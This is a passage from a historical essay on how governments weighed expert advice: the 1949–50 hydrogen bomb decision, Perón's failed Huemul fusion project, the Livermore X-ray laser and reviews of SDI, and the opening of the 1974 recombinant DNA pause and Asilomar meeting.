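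Teller also tried to recruit Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe had "the greatest misgivings" and stayed away at first. In *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, written in 1954 and published in 1982, he disputed a popular book on the subject. According to the book, Teller had assured Lawrence that Los Alamos and Princeton would begin machine calculations on the Super immediately. Bethe pointed out that neither place had a fast computer.

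Borden and McMahon needed little persuading to support the hydrogen bomb. A subcommittee of the Joint Committee visited Berkeley and Los Alamos that autumn, and the AEC told Truman that its members "came away with enthusiasm". Congress was well informed, but some of its information came from the physicists who most wanted the bomb.

### The advisory committee says no

The General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October, with eight of its nine members present. It heard from a senior State Department official, the AEC's intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

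The General Advisory Committee (1949) first recommended more fission weapons, and wanted the AEC to study new plants for making bomb material and work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It then described the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, and gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The only limit on the size of the explosion was the difficulty of delivering the bomb, and the members expected damage over hundreds of square miles. They warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked.

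No member of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee favoured an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed an annex saying that the United States should never produce one, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, America's stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

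In June 1945 Oppenheimer and Fermi sat on the panel that said scientists had no special competence in political or military problems. In the hydrogen bomb report they went far beyond their legal remit and gave their views on world opinion, deterrence and morality. Bethe thought the report was best read as "a prayer for some solution", since scientists were not especially qualified to find one.

He also argued that Oppenheimer opposed only a crash programme, and quoted a letter in which Oppenheimer told Conant that it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". But the annex that Oppenheimer signed a few days later says a super bomb "should never be produced", which is hard to read as an objection only to a crash programme.

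### The advice that reached Truman

The commission could have settled the matter itself, but considered it too important to do so. On 9 November it sent Truman a memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), with the advisers' report attached. The commissioners said they would be remiss if they discussed only cost and feasibility. They also warned him that several scientists had "become missionaries for the project", that equally distinguished scientists disagreed, and that the Joint Committee would probably act soon.

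Lilienthal, Smyth and Sumner Pike voted against developing the Super at that time. Smyth argued that a refusal would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead, and admitted his "lack of special competence" in such questions. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly first, then develop the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

McMahon answered the advisers in a long letter to Truman that month. He asked why they singled out the Super if it did no more than existing bombs, and how existing bombs could be an adequate reply if it did far more. He calculated that it would take about 143 fission bombs to devastate the thousand square miles that one Super might, and saw "no moral dividing line" between the two. He suspected that the advisers' five-year estimate was "an attempt to dampen feelings of urgency".

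In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) objected to who was giving the advice. He wrote that the AEC was competent to say whether the bomb would work, how long it would take and what it would do, but that the Defense Department should judge the bomb's military value and the State Department its diplomatic effects. He then gave his own opinion that "a government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds.

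| | Chance of success | Time needed | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee | Better than even | Within five years | No all-out effort |
| AEC majority | Better than even | At least three years | Not at this time |
| McMahon | Highly probable | Early 1952 | All-out effort |
| Strauss | Better than even | About two years | Highest priority |

Three of the four gave the same odds that the bomb could be built, so they disagreed mainly about its consequences. Their agreement on feasibility was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they all relied on the same work, most of which Teller's group had done by 1946. They were therefore not independent experts in Goldman's sense.

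The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The United States Military Position*, dated 23 November 1949, says it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb, and calls for a programme to determine whether the bomb is feasible.

### Seven minutes in January

Truman gave the question to a committee of three: Dean Acheson, the secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense; and Lilienthal. They met as a group only twice, partly because Johnson and Lilienthal got on badly. George Kennan, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, wrote Acheson a long paper against the Super, but Acheson did not see how America could persuade Stalin to disarm by setting an example.

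Meanwhile the secret had got out. Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, had talked about a superbomb on television on 1 November, and by January newspapers were covering it widely.

On 31 January 1950 the three men took their recommendation to President Truman in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. By the usual account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said there was no choice. Lilienthal had signed the recommendation but tried to explain his doubts. According to his journal, Truman cut him short and said there had been so much talk in Congress and elsewhere that he had no alternative.

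Truman's order was more limited than people remember. In *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (Truman, 1950), he told the AEC to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible and to settle the scale and pace of the work with the Defense Department. In his public statement, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he said only that the AEC would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

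That resembles Roosevelt's instruction to Bush in October 1941, except that Truman's letter also told officials to start work on the bomb's other components and the means of carrying it before anyone knew whether the bomb would work, as Foster recalls in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. Truman went further in early March and secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books. Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet spy at Los Alamos, had attended a secret conference on the Super in 1946 and had confessed in London on 27 January. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, think his exposure definitely influenced the March order.

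### The design that did not work

The argument was about one particular design, which physicists now call the classical Super: a cylinder of liquid deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, with a fission bomb at one end. The bomb would heat some of the deuterium until its nuclei fused, and the heat from this fusion would ignite the deuterium next to it, so that the burning spread along the cylinder.

The hydrogen bomb had to ignite its deuterium fuel, and a fission bomb was not hot enough to do this directly, so designers planned to add some tritium. Tritium is an even heavier form of hydrogen that fuses with deuterium at a lower temperature and could ignite the rest of the fuel. It is very scarce in nature, so reactors have to make it. According to Hirsch and Mathews, a reactor that makes one kilogram of tritium could have made about 70 kilograms of plutonium instead, enough for more than a dozen atomic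 bombs.

Early in 1950 the Los Alamos mathematician Stanislaw Ulam checked on his own initiative how much tritium the Super would need. With one assistant, Cornelius Everett, and no high-speed computer, he found that it would need far more than Teller's group had estimated.

Second, the fusion reaction had to spread through the deuterium. That summer Ulam and Fermi calculated that it probably would not, because the deuterium would lose heat faster than fusion could replace it. The design might have worked if deuterium nuclei fused two or three times more readily than physicists then believed, but new measurements in 1951 showed that they fused less readily than believed.

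In March 1950 Truman ordered an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. Five months later, Los Alamos reported in *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) that it was "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or economically sensible.

The solution came in early 1951. Ulam had been looking for ways to use bomb material more economically, and suggested using one fission bomb to compress the material in a second device. Teller saw that compression could make the fusion bomb work, and that radiation from the fission bomb could do the compressing. Compression helps because, at a given temperature, the energy held in radiation is proportional to volume. If the fuel shrinks to a tenth of its volume, filling it with radiation takes only about a tenth as much energy, which leaves more to keep the nuclei hot.

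In June 1951 the General Advisory Committee met in Princeton to hear about the new design and backed it at once. Oppenheimer later testified that he and his colleagues would never have opposed the development if this had been the proposal in 1949. That is odd, because the new design made the bomb more likely to work but no less a weapon of genocide. Perhaps the technical doubts mattered more in 1949 than the annexes suggest, or perhaps the members thought that once a hydrogen bomb was clearly possible, the Soviet Union would build one.

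The first full test, called Mike, took place on 1 November 1952 and released the energy of about ten million tons of TNT. The device weighed about 80 tons, so it was not yet a usable weapon, but Los Alamos tested lighter designs in the spring of 1954. The committee had forecast a better than even chance of success within five years, and that forecast came true, though with a design none of its members had imagined.

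### Bethe and Teller

In his *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (May 1952), Bethe told the AEC's chairman that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong". He did not blame Teller for the errors, because the computers of 1946 could not handle the problem. In his 1954 article, he reported a more serious complaint from Los Alamos, that Teller had drawn the laboratory and the country into "an adventurous program" although he must have realised that his calculations were far from finished.

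Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that Ulam's and Fermi's calculations could have been done earlier, since the data were available. Richard Garwin, who designed the experiment behind the 1951 measurements, told them the same about the measurements. He suspected that some people, maybe including Teller, were "happier thinking of optimistic cross-sections than getting the facts". (A cross-section measures how readily nuclei react.)

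Teller later accepted that Ulam's work proved the early design wrong. But he denied that the project had been premature, and thought it had started far too late. In an August 1952 reply to Bethe, he said that work on the Super had almost stood still between the spring of 1946 and January 1950. Gorelik (2020), in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, quotes him calling the 1951 invention "a relatively slight modification of ideas generally known in 1946". Teller testified in 1954 that America would have had the bomb in 1947 if people like Fermi and Bethe had worked on the problem after the war.

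Bethe replied that there were no lost years. Citing the laboratory's monthly reports, he wrote that the theoretical division had spent about half its time on thermonuclear problems between 1946 and 1949, and he corrected his own testimony that the share was small. A hydrogen bomb also needed an advanced fission bomb to set it off, and Los Alamos did not know how to build a suitable one until 1950 or 1951.

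Teller played down his own greatest invention, while Bethe called it a stroke of genius. Each man's view of the invention fitted his view of the programme. If the idea was easy, as Teller suggested, America had wasted years and the Soviet Union might already have it. Bethe's view that it was a lucky inspiration implied that harder work would not have produced it sooner and that the Soviets were unlikely to have found it too.

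Soviet records that neither Teller nor Bethe could see at the time partly support both men. Gorelik reports that Fuchs had sent Moscow the idea of compression by radiation in 1948, so Teller was right that it already existed. But Yakov Zeldovich, the able physicist in charge of the Soviet version of the Super, ignored it, and Teller himself did not see how to use it for five years. Andrei Sakharov made the same discovery about three years after Teller. Since two programmes made the discovery independently, it was probably less of an accident than Bethe believed, though by the time Sakharov made it, the Mike test had shown Soviet physicists that a solution existed.

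Bethe also conceded that Ulam's and Fermi's results would have led nearly every scientist to give up, and that only Teller's "persistent belief" kept the programme going. He worried that the episode would lead government administrators to expect similar miracles elsewhere. Teller was still promising remarkable weapons in the 1980s, when he championed an X-ray laser for missile defence.

### Did oversight fail?

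The case that expert oversight failed is strongest on feasibility. Two men working largely by hand found the flaw in the design within months, but nobody responsible for oversight had asked for this check before the president committed himself. The General Advisory Committee, which was best placed to ask, wrote of "very great uncertainties" and recommended further theoretical studies, but said that such studies "could not be decisive". Although theory could not prove that a design would work, the calculations in 1950 showed that this one almost certainly would not.

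The decisions also came in a poor order. In a paper quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the three-man committee raised the question of whether a programme to determine feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions about the weapon. On the same day he approved the programme, Truman ordered a review of national strategy to consider such matters. By the time officials finished the review in April, he had already ordered an all-out effort.

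Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to help. The advisory committee and most of the commissioners had wanted Truman to tell the public what the weapon was and what it would do, but he told officials to release nothing further. In 1952, The Nation's *Thoughts on the H-Bomb* asked how effective civilian control could be when so few civilians could get the information they needed.

Expert oversight addressed the consequences of the weapon much better in 1949 than it had during the war. Churchill had refused to let Anderson's colleagues study the question, and Bush never sent Roosevelt the plan for international control that he and Conant had written. In 1949, Truman received the strongest available case against the hydrogen bomb in writing, with the technical facts attached, and had it for nearly twelve weeks before deciding. He also heard from the military, the State Department and Congress.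 The final meeting lasted seven minutes, which would be shocking only if Truman had not considered the matter before.

On this view, Truman weighed the advisers' objections against the danger that the Soviet Union would have a hydrogen bomb and the United States would not, and making that kind of choice is the job of elected leaders. Even Bethe could "well understand" why Truman felt forced to go ahead.

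It is less clear how much Truman weighed the advice he received. At the meeting he reportedly asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, and by Lilienthal's account he thought Congress and the press had left him no choice. The Joint Committee, which was part of the new oversight system, had helped to close off his options and so made it harder for him to use advice from another part of that system.

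### What the Soviet Union was doing

Truman turned out to be right about the Soviet Union. According to Gorelik, Soviet physicists had worked on the Super since 1946, and in June 1948 the government brought in a second group, including Sakharov. Within months they had two designs. Sakharov wrote in 1989 that Stalin and Beria would not have given up the weapon in any case, and would have seen American restraint as a trick or as a sign of stupidity or weakness.

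This weakens the argument of the advisory committee's majority, who hoped that America could limit war by setting an example. It weakens Fermi and Rabi's argument less, because their pledge would have relied on detecting tests. Bethe still thought in 1954 that the pledge was worth trying, because no country could trust such a complicated weapon without testing it. McMahon objected that detecting a Soviet test would be little comfort if America was by then far behind.

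But Soviet progress does not justify the hurry. Zeldovich's group was working on the same mistaken design as Teller's, and did not abandon it until the end of 1953. Beria had made the mistake harder to correct by refusing to show Sakharov's group the spies' reports. The Soviet test of August 1953 used Sakharov's layered design. Bethe, who chaired the American committee that analysed the results, says it was not a true hydrogen bomb. The Soviets first tested a true one in late 1955, three years after the American Mike test.

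The United States could therefore have spent much of 1950 on theory alone, as Bethe later suggested, without falling behind. It also had a good fallback in a 500-kiloton fission bomb, nearly forty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, which was being designed by 1952. Although Truman could not have known how slowly the Soviet programme was going, he could have learned that nobody had properly checked the American design.

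The American programme may even have helped the Soviet one. Hirsch and Mathews argue that fallout from the Mike test could have shown Soviet scientists that the fuel had been highly compressed, and Bethe agreed. Gorelik, however, believes that Sakharov made the discovery independently. Vannevar Bush had urged the government to postpone the test, partly because he thought it would help the Russians.

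The government later punished its most prominent dissenter. In November 1953 Borden, who had by then left the Joint Committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Strauss was now chairman of the AEC, and at its hearings in 1954 officials used Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb as evidence against him. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in other hands. The commission voted four to one to withdraw Oppenheimer's security clearance, with Smyth dissenting.

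## What happened when the enthusiasts were wrong?

The people who lobbied for the atomic and hydrogen bombs look farsighted now because physicists eventually built both, but governments have also backed confident scientists whose projects never worked. Juan Perón, the president of Argentina, paid for a fusion reactor that never produced fusion, and Ronald Reagan's administration spent years on a laser weapon powered by a nuclear explosion. In both cases the researchers had readings that looked like success, but other scientists later traced them to something else.

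### Perón's fusion reactor

Perón wanted atomic energy but had fallen out with the people best able to advise him on it. Soon after his election in 1946, he began purging the universities, and more than a thousand professors resigned or lost their posts. Enrique Gaviola, perhaps Argentina's most prominent physicist, proposed a national research commission, then objected when Perón decided to put it under military control.

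Ronald Richter, an Austrian scientist, arrived in Argentina in August 1948 and met Perón eight days later through Kurt Tank, a German aircraft designer who was building a jet fighter for the country. Richter promised unlimited power from controlled fusion. Perón later told reporters that Richter had explained "all the secrets of nuclear physics" in half an hour, and that he now had a pretty good idea of the subject himself. Perón extended to Richter the trust he already had in Tank, which is what Levy says novices do, but Tank's talent for aircraft did not qualify him to judge fusion research.

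After a fire at his first laboratory, Richter blamed saboteurs and travelled abroad, which amounted to a threat to leave for good. Perón gave him Huemul Island, in a Patagonian lake, and construction there caused a national shortage of bricks and cement. Workers built a concrete reactor 12 metres wide, but Richter made them tear it down because of a crack.

Richter did his experiments in a smaller reactor, where he passed an electric discharge through lithium and hydrogen. To estimate the temperature, he photographed the spectrum of the light. Atoms move faster in a hotter gas, and their motion broadens the lines in the spectrum. On 16 February 1951 he decided that the lines were broad enough to prove fusion. A week later a technician suggested that someone had accidentally tilted the photographic plate while setting up the run. Richter refused to repeat the run and soon ordered the reactor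 dismantled.

Perón announced the success to the world on 24 March. He said Argentina would one day sell energy in containers the size of a milk bottle, and two weeks later he gave Richter a medal.

Foreign physicists were sceptical. According to Time's *Energy of the Pampas*, they thought of the discovery as "the baloney bomb", and few in the United States had heard of Richter. Teller remarked that Richter sounded like a genius in one line and crazy in the next. But many were still reserving final judgement, because Richter might have produced a few reactions on a tiny scale and wrongly assumed that he could scale them up. Perón had promised to distribute radioactive isotopes, and Time quoted James Arnold, of the University of Chicago, as saying that the proof would come when Perón did so.

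At Princeton, the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer read the newspaper reports and concluded that Richter's device could not deliver enough energy to heat the gas to fusion temperatures. While thinking about how to do better, he designed a magnetic container for hot gas, which he called a stellarator. The Atomic Energy Commission gave him $50,000 to build an experimental one. British and Soviet fusion researchers also found it easier to get money after Perón's announcement, so the false claim helped start some serious research.

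### What the Argentine reviewers found

Perón missed several chances to learn the truth. That spring he took charge of the island programme himself, and Time reported that Cornelis Bakker, a leading Dutch nuclear physicist, had arrived there in great secrecy. Richter would not show Bakker the reactors, but Perón still offered to buy him two particle accelerators from a Dutch company.

Colonel González, who handled the project's logistics, also grew suspicious. According to Puglisi, writing for Argentina's Naval Centre, González consulted Gaviola and then convened a commission of professors and others, who expressed grave doubts. In early 1952 González told Perón that either he or Richter had to go, and Perón let him resign. His replacement was Pedro Iraolagoitía, a navy captain who had been Perón's aide. Iraolagoitía soon complained too and persuaded Perón to order an investigation.

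The investigators were a priest, two engineers, Iraolagoitía himself and José Balseiro, a 33-year-old physicist whom the government had called home from a research post in Manchester. They watched Richter demonstrate his equipment from 5 to 8 September 1952 and finished separate reports a week later.

Balseiro calculated that fusion would need a temperature of about 40 million degrees, while the electric arc could reach 100,000 at most. He also noticed that Richter's radiation detectors jumped whenever the arc fired, even with no fuel in the reactor. The detectors the team had brought showed little activity throughout.

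Mario Báncora, one of the engineers, explained why in a report whose ending Luzuriaga (2005) translates in *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive*. Báncora recognised the apparatus as a "singing arc", a device about fifty years old that early radio engineers had used to send signals over more than 500 kilometres. It gives off ultraviolet light and strong electromagnetic disturbances, both of which can set off a Geiger counter. Richter had found that the counters responded more strongly when he added hydrogen, as would be expected if it were fusing. Báncora pointed out that hydrogen also cools the arc and raises its frequency, which makes the counters respond more strongly without fusion. To check, he built an arc in his own laboratory, put a counter a metre and a half away, and got the same signals.

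Perón let Richter reply and appointed two more physicists to assess both the reply and Balseiro's report. They sided with Balseiro. In November soldiers occupied the island and found that many of the instruments were not connected. Physics Today's *End of a Project* (1953) cited a newspaper report that the government had dismissed all 300 workers. An estimate from the time put the project's cost at about $15 million, or 300 times what the Americans gave Spitzer for his first machine.

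Luzuriaga thinks Richter was deluding himself, and that he got away with it for so long because the project was secret and Argentina's physicists distrusted the government. The science was easy to check. The first review took ten days, but Perón did not order it until four years after he met Richter.

### What the X-ray laser was supposed to do

In a laser, many atoms absorb energy and then release it together as a beam. A powerful X-ray laser needs an enormous amount of energy in an extremely short time. Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the California weapons laboratory that Teller had helped to found, planned to supply it with a nuclear bomb. They imagined a bomb in space surrounded by as many as fifty thin rods, each pointing at a different Soviet missile. When the bomb exploded, each rod would emit a beam of X-rays in the instant before it was destroyed.

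The weapon, called Excalibur, appealed to supporters of missile defence because one bomb might destroy dozens of missiles before they released their warheads. After an underground test in November 1980 that seemed to work, Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood went to Washington to ask for more money.

Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, set up a panel of outside experts to study such ideas. In 1982 the panel asked Livermore for an assessment. Roy Woodruff, who ran nuclear weapon design there, led the assessment, which was cautious. Livermore would need $150 million to $200 million a year for six years just to find out whether the weapon was feasible. The panel concluded that nobody could yet regard it as a military technology. Teller was furious. In September he met Reagan and, by one account, told him that the system could be ready in five years.

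On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", a phrase quoted in Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*. The programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars.

It is not clear how much Teller had to do with this. The journalist William Broad credits him with convincing Reagan, but an official who sat in on the September meeting thought Teller had only confused the president. Charles Townes, a co-inventor of the laser who served on Keyworth's panel, thought a briefing by the Joint Chiefs of Staff mattered more. Reagan had long disliked relying on the threat of retaliation, so he probably needed little persuading. He decided on the speech before many of the studies of missile defence were finished, and even Keyworth heard about it only a few weeks in advance.

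### Woodruff's unsent letters

The best record of what Teller and Wood told officials is *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The report traces their claims through the laboratory's files.

On 22 December 1983, after another underground test, Teller wrote to Keyworth that three measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. Six days later, Woodruff drafted a correction. He wanted to say "solid qualitative agreement", meaning that the results matched the predictions less closely, and to add that nobody could yet judge whether a weapon was feasible. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that he not send it, saying that Keyworth was a physicist himself and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

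A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a far brighter version of the weapon called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single one "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile. Livermore had not carried out a nuclear test of this version, which existed mainly as a theory.

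Woodruff drafted a letter to Nitze saying that such a weapon was "not impossible, but very unlikely". He thought that at the current level of funding, Livermore would not achieve even the original Excalibur's brightness that century. Batzel again preferred that he not send the letter, this time because it discussed budgets, and told him to make his case in person. Woodruff briefed Nitze for two hours in February 1985 but left nothing in writing. McFarlane never got a correction, because Woodruff had assumed that Batzel would object to that letter too.

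In April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA, using test results that Livermore later found to be wrong. The laboratory had been measuring the laser beam by the glow of the beryllium reflectors that the beam struck. George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, had already warned in a memo that heat from the bomb could make the reflectors glow as well. Physicists at Los Alamos later found that he was right. When Livermore switched to a different kind of reflector in a test that December, the laser produced at best a tenth of the predicted output.

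Richter and the Livermore team had made much the same mistake. Neither had established what their instruments would show without the effect they were looking for. The Livermore physicists were far more competent than Richter, and their experiment was much harder to check because each attempt needed a nuclear explosion.

Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985 and, by his own account, ended up with entry-level status. He filed a formal grievance in 1987, which someone leaked to the press. *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading 'Star Wars' Data*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the University of California, which ran the laboratory, then promised him a suitable job. It also quoted Representative George Brown, who had asked for the audit, as saying that he had never given Teller's reports "very high marks", though others might have.

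### What the auditors could and could not settle

The audit gave Woodruff only partial support. GAO confirmed that Batzel had discouraged the letters, but found that Livermore's official statements, including some of Woodruff's own, resembled most of the claims he objected to. In January 1984, for example, Woodruff told Keyworth and others in a memorandum that two of Teller's three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". After Teller's letters of December 1984, Woodruff and his colleagues began to mention the Super-Excalibur goal in their own presentations, but gave no date for it.

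This does not show that Teller's claims were true. The auditors compared them with Livermore's official statements and did not try to decide whether those or Teller's were correct. They found no general agreement among the laboratory scientists they asked. If the official statements were also too optimistic, the comparison would make Teller's claims look more accurate than they were.

The Department of Energy had held its own inquiry in 1987. One of its two investigators, John Foster, had helped found Livermore and once directed it. The other, George Dacey, was president of another weapons laboratory. They agreed that Teller and Wood had been optimistic, but thought the two had spoken as individuals, not for Livermore. The officials who had heard from the two men, including Keyworth, McFarlane and Nitze, told Foster that they did not feel misled. To them, the presentations had seemed no different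 from those of other experts with "visionary" ideas.

Representative Pete Stark later asked GAO to retract its report, which he called misleading and biased. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* says the agency refused.

### The outside studies of missile defence

The American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, decided in November 1983 to study laser and particle-beam weapons. Two leading laser physicists co-chaired the panel, which included several members from military and government laboratories but nobody then at Livermore. The members had access to classified information.

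Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, in *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, estimated that it would take "a decade or more of intensive research" just to learn enough to make an informed decision about whether such weapons could work. Every candidate needed to be at least a hundred times better in power and beam quality before it could be seriously considered for missile defence. The X-ray laser was at an earlier stage than some of the others, and many of its physical concepts still needed testing.

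The panel accepted that Livermore had demonstrated an X-ray laser, though some physicists at Los Alamos doubted it. The panel's original plan had left out lasers powered by nuclear explosions because the subject was too secret, but a subcommittee eventually reviewed them. Two sentences of the panel's verdict, including its statement that nobody had proved a "militarily useful" X-ray laser possible, closely follow a 1985 public statement by George Miller, Woodruff's deputy and later his successor. The panel seems to have relied heavily on the laboratory it was reviewing for its judgment of this weapon.

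The panel was more independent about the consequences. In the conclusions printed by Physics Today, it warned that a working X-ray laser would be "a particularly serious threat" to any defence based in space. The laser would be light enough to launch at the last moment, so the Soviet Union could use one to destroy American satellites just before an attack. If Teller had been right about the physics, the weapon he promoted for defence might have made the rest of the defence system useless.

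The panel finished its work in about a year and a half, then waited seven months for permission to publish. According to Physics Today, the office that ran SDI said roughly half of the 800-page typescript contained classified material. The panel rewrote those sections, rejected one censored version and negotiated to restore some of the cuts. The report came out in April 1987.

According to *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics* in The Scientist, the only technical challenge to the report came from Wood and Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos. Canavan thought the panel was too pessimistic and debated the point with its co-chairmen, Bloembergen and Patel, in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (1987).

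Congress also had its own scientific advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment. The office published *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), which dealt mainly with the policy background, at the request of the House Armed Services Committee and others. It followed that report with a more technical study, *SDI* (1988).

The 1988 study looked at the whole system, including its software. Computers would have to direct the defence against thousands of warheads arriving within minutes, without ever having been tested in a real attack. According to Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, the office thought the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone needed it, and doubted that programmers could write the software in the foreseeable future. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that the Soviet Union might also be able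 to disable an early version with nuclear missiles.

The Defense Department had formally asked the office to withdraw an earlier paper on missile defence, citing "numerous errors". The Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology* defends that request and accuses some of the office's staff of being more interested in discrediting SDI than in balanced analysis. The foundation was not neutral, since it had hosted meetings where Teller and others planned how to present space weapons to Reagan.

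### Did the reviews change policy?

The reviews of the X-ray laser had much less effect than the Argentine review did. Funding for the laser peaked in 1987, the year the physicists reported. The 1988 budget ended its development as a weapon, after ten years of effort and a series of disappointing tests. The reviews may have contributed, but the tests alone would have made the weapon hard to justify.

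SDI itself survived, and in 1988 it still cost about $4 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Catastrophic Failure*. That March, Teller and Wood presented Reagan with a new idea, thousands of small rockets that would destroy missiles by colliding with them, and he was enthusiastic again.

The most serious consequence may have been diplomatic. At Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years if the United States kept SDI in the laboratory during that time. Reagan refused. A test ten months earlier had shown how weak the X-ray laser was. People still argue about how much the laser influenced his decision, and the deal might have collapsed over something else.

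| Review | Who ordered it | Independence | Access to evidence | Time taken | What the leader did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentine investigation, 1952 | Perón | Mostly outsiders, plus the project's new supervisor | Saw the equipment running and used their own detectors | Ten days | Closed the project |
| White House panel, 1982 | Keyworth | Outside experts | Partly Livermore's own assessments | Up to a year | Reagan announced SDI anyway |
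| Physical Society, 1987 | The society itself | High overall, but lower on the X-ray laser | Classified information | About 18 months, then seven for clearance | Reagan continued SDI |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1988 | Congress | Worked for Congress, not the Pentagon | Some classified information | About two years | Reagan continued SDI |
| GAO, 1988 | Representative Brown | Outside the laboratory, but used its official view as the standard | Laboratory files and interviews | Eight months | No ruling on who was right |

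Perón's investigators had the easiest job, because they could stand beside the machine and measure it. They also reported to Perón, who had asked for their opinion and could shut it down. Reagan had not asked for most of the American studies, and he had promised the country a missile defence before they appeared. A larger or more distinguished panel would probably have done little to overcome those obstacles.

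SDI's supporters could also fairly say the reviews did not refute it. The American Physical Society's panel said there was not enough information to decide either way. That was a good reason to do more research, but not to promise a shield or give up an arms agreement to protect one.

### Could the leaders have told the difference?

Governments could not tell from the researchers' enthusiasm whether they were right, because it looked much the same either way. In 1941 the British physicists were confident that a bomb could be built and urged speed because Germany might build one first. Teller gave similar reasons for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and the X-ray laser in the 1980s, with the Soviet Union as the rival. Sincerity is no guide either, since even Richter seems to have believed in his reactor.

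Teller's past success was misleading. He had persisted with the hydrogen bomb, and it had worked, so an official in 1984 had some reason to take his confidence seriously and to suspect that his more cautious colleagues were wrong again.

How researchers respond to a proposed check is a more useful sign. The MAUD Committee had pointed out the weakest part of its own case, whereas Richter refused to repeat his experiment. Before the December 1985 test, Los Alamos urged Livermore to design a new sensor, but Livermore declined because a delay of about six months would have "unfavorable political repercussions for the program". An official does not need to understand fusion or X-rays to ask what the instruments would show if the idea were wrong, or to notice when researchers do not want to find out.

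But this shows an official only how good the present evidence is. A government that concluded in 1949 that a hydrogen bomb was impossible, because nobody had properly checked Teller's design, would have been wrong.

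## Did biology do better?

Leo Szilard and his colleagues in Chicago tried to warn their government about a weapon they had already helped to build. Biologists did better in 1974, when they publicly asked one another to postpone certain experiments with new genetic techniques before anyone was known to have been harmed. But in the same years, a Soviet biochemist persuaded his government to use those techniques to make weapons.

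### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In recombinant DNA research, biologists cut a stretch of DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, usually a bacterium. The bacterium copies the new DNA whenever it divides and can make the protein that DNA encodes, which is how bacteria came to make human insulin.

Robert Pollack, a virus researcher at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island, raised the first objection in 1971, when he learned that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Pollack telephoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria got out. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

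By 1973 many more laboratories could do this kind of work. Biologists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and Berg became chairman of a committee. In July 1974 its members published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria tumour-virus genes, new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. They had no legal power to enforce the pause, but researchers seem to have complied. The pause would also delay the members' own research, which made their warning unusually credible by Goldman's test of interests.

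About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide what should happen next. They included 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the likely hazard. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets, and others biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants thought a few experiments too dangerous to do for the time being.

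The scientists also had a practical reason to agree. According to Michigan Public (2025), the lawyers warned that if researchers did not take the lead in being careful, "there would be others who would step in" who knew less and cared less about the scientists' enthusiasm. Katja Grace's case study of the meeting lists legal liability and possible legislation among the pressures on the participants.

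### Did the scientists keep the question too narrow?

The organising committee consisted of scientists, including Berg, David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the British biologist Sydney Brenner. They limited the meeting to accidental harm from laboratory work, setting aside the use of the technique to make weapons and the question of whether anyone should alter human genes.

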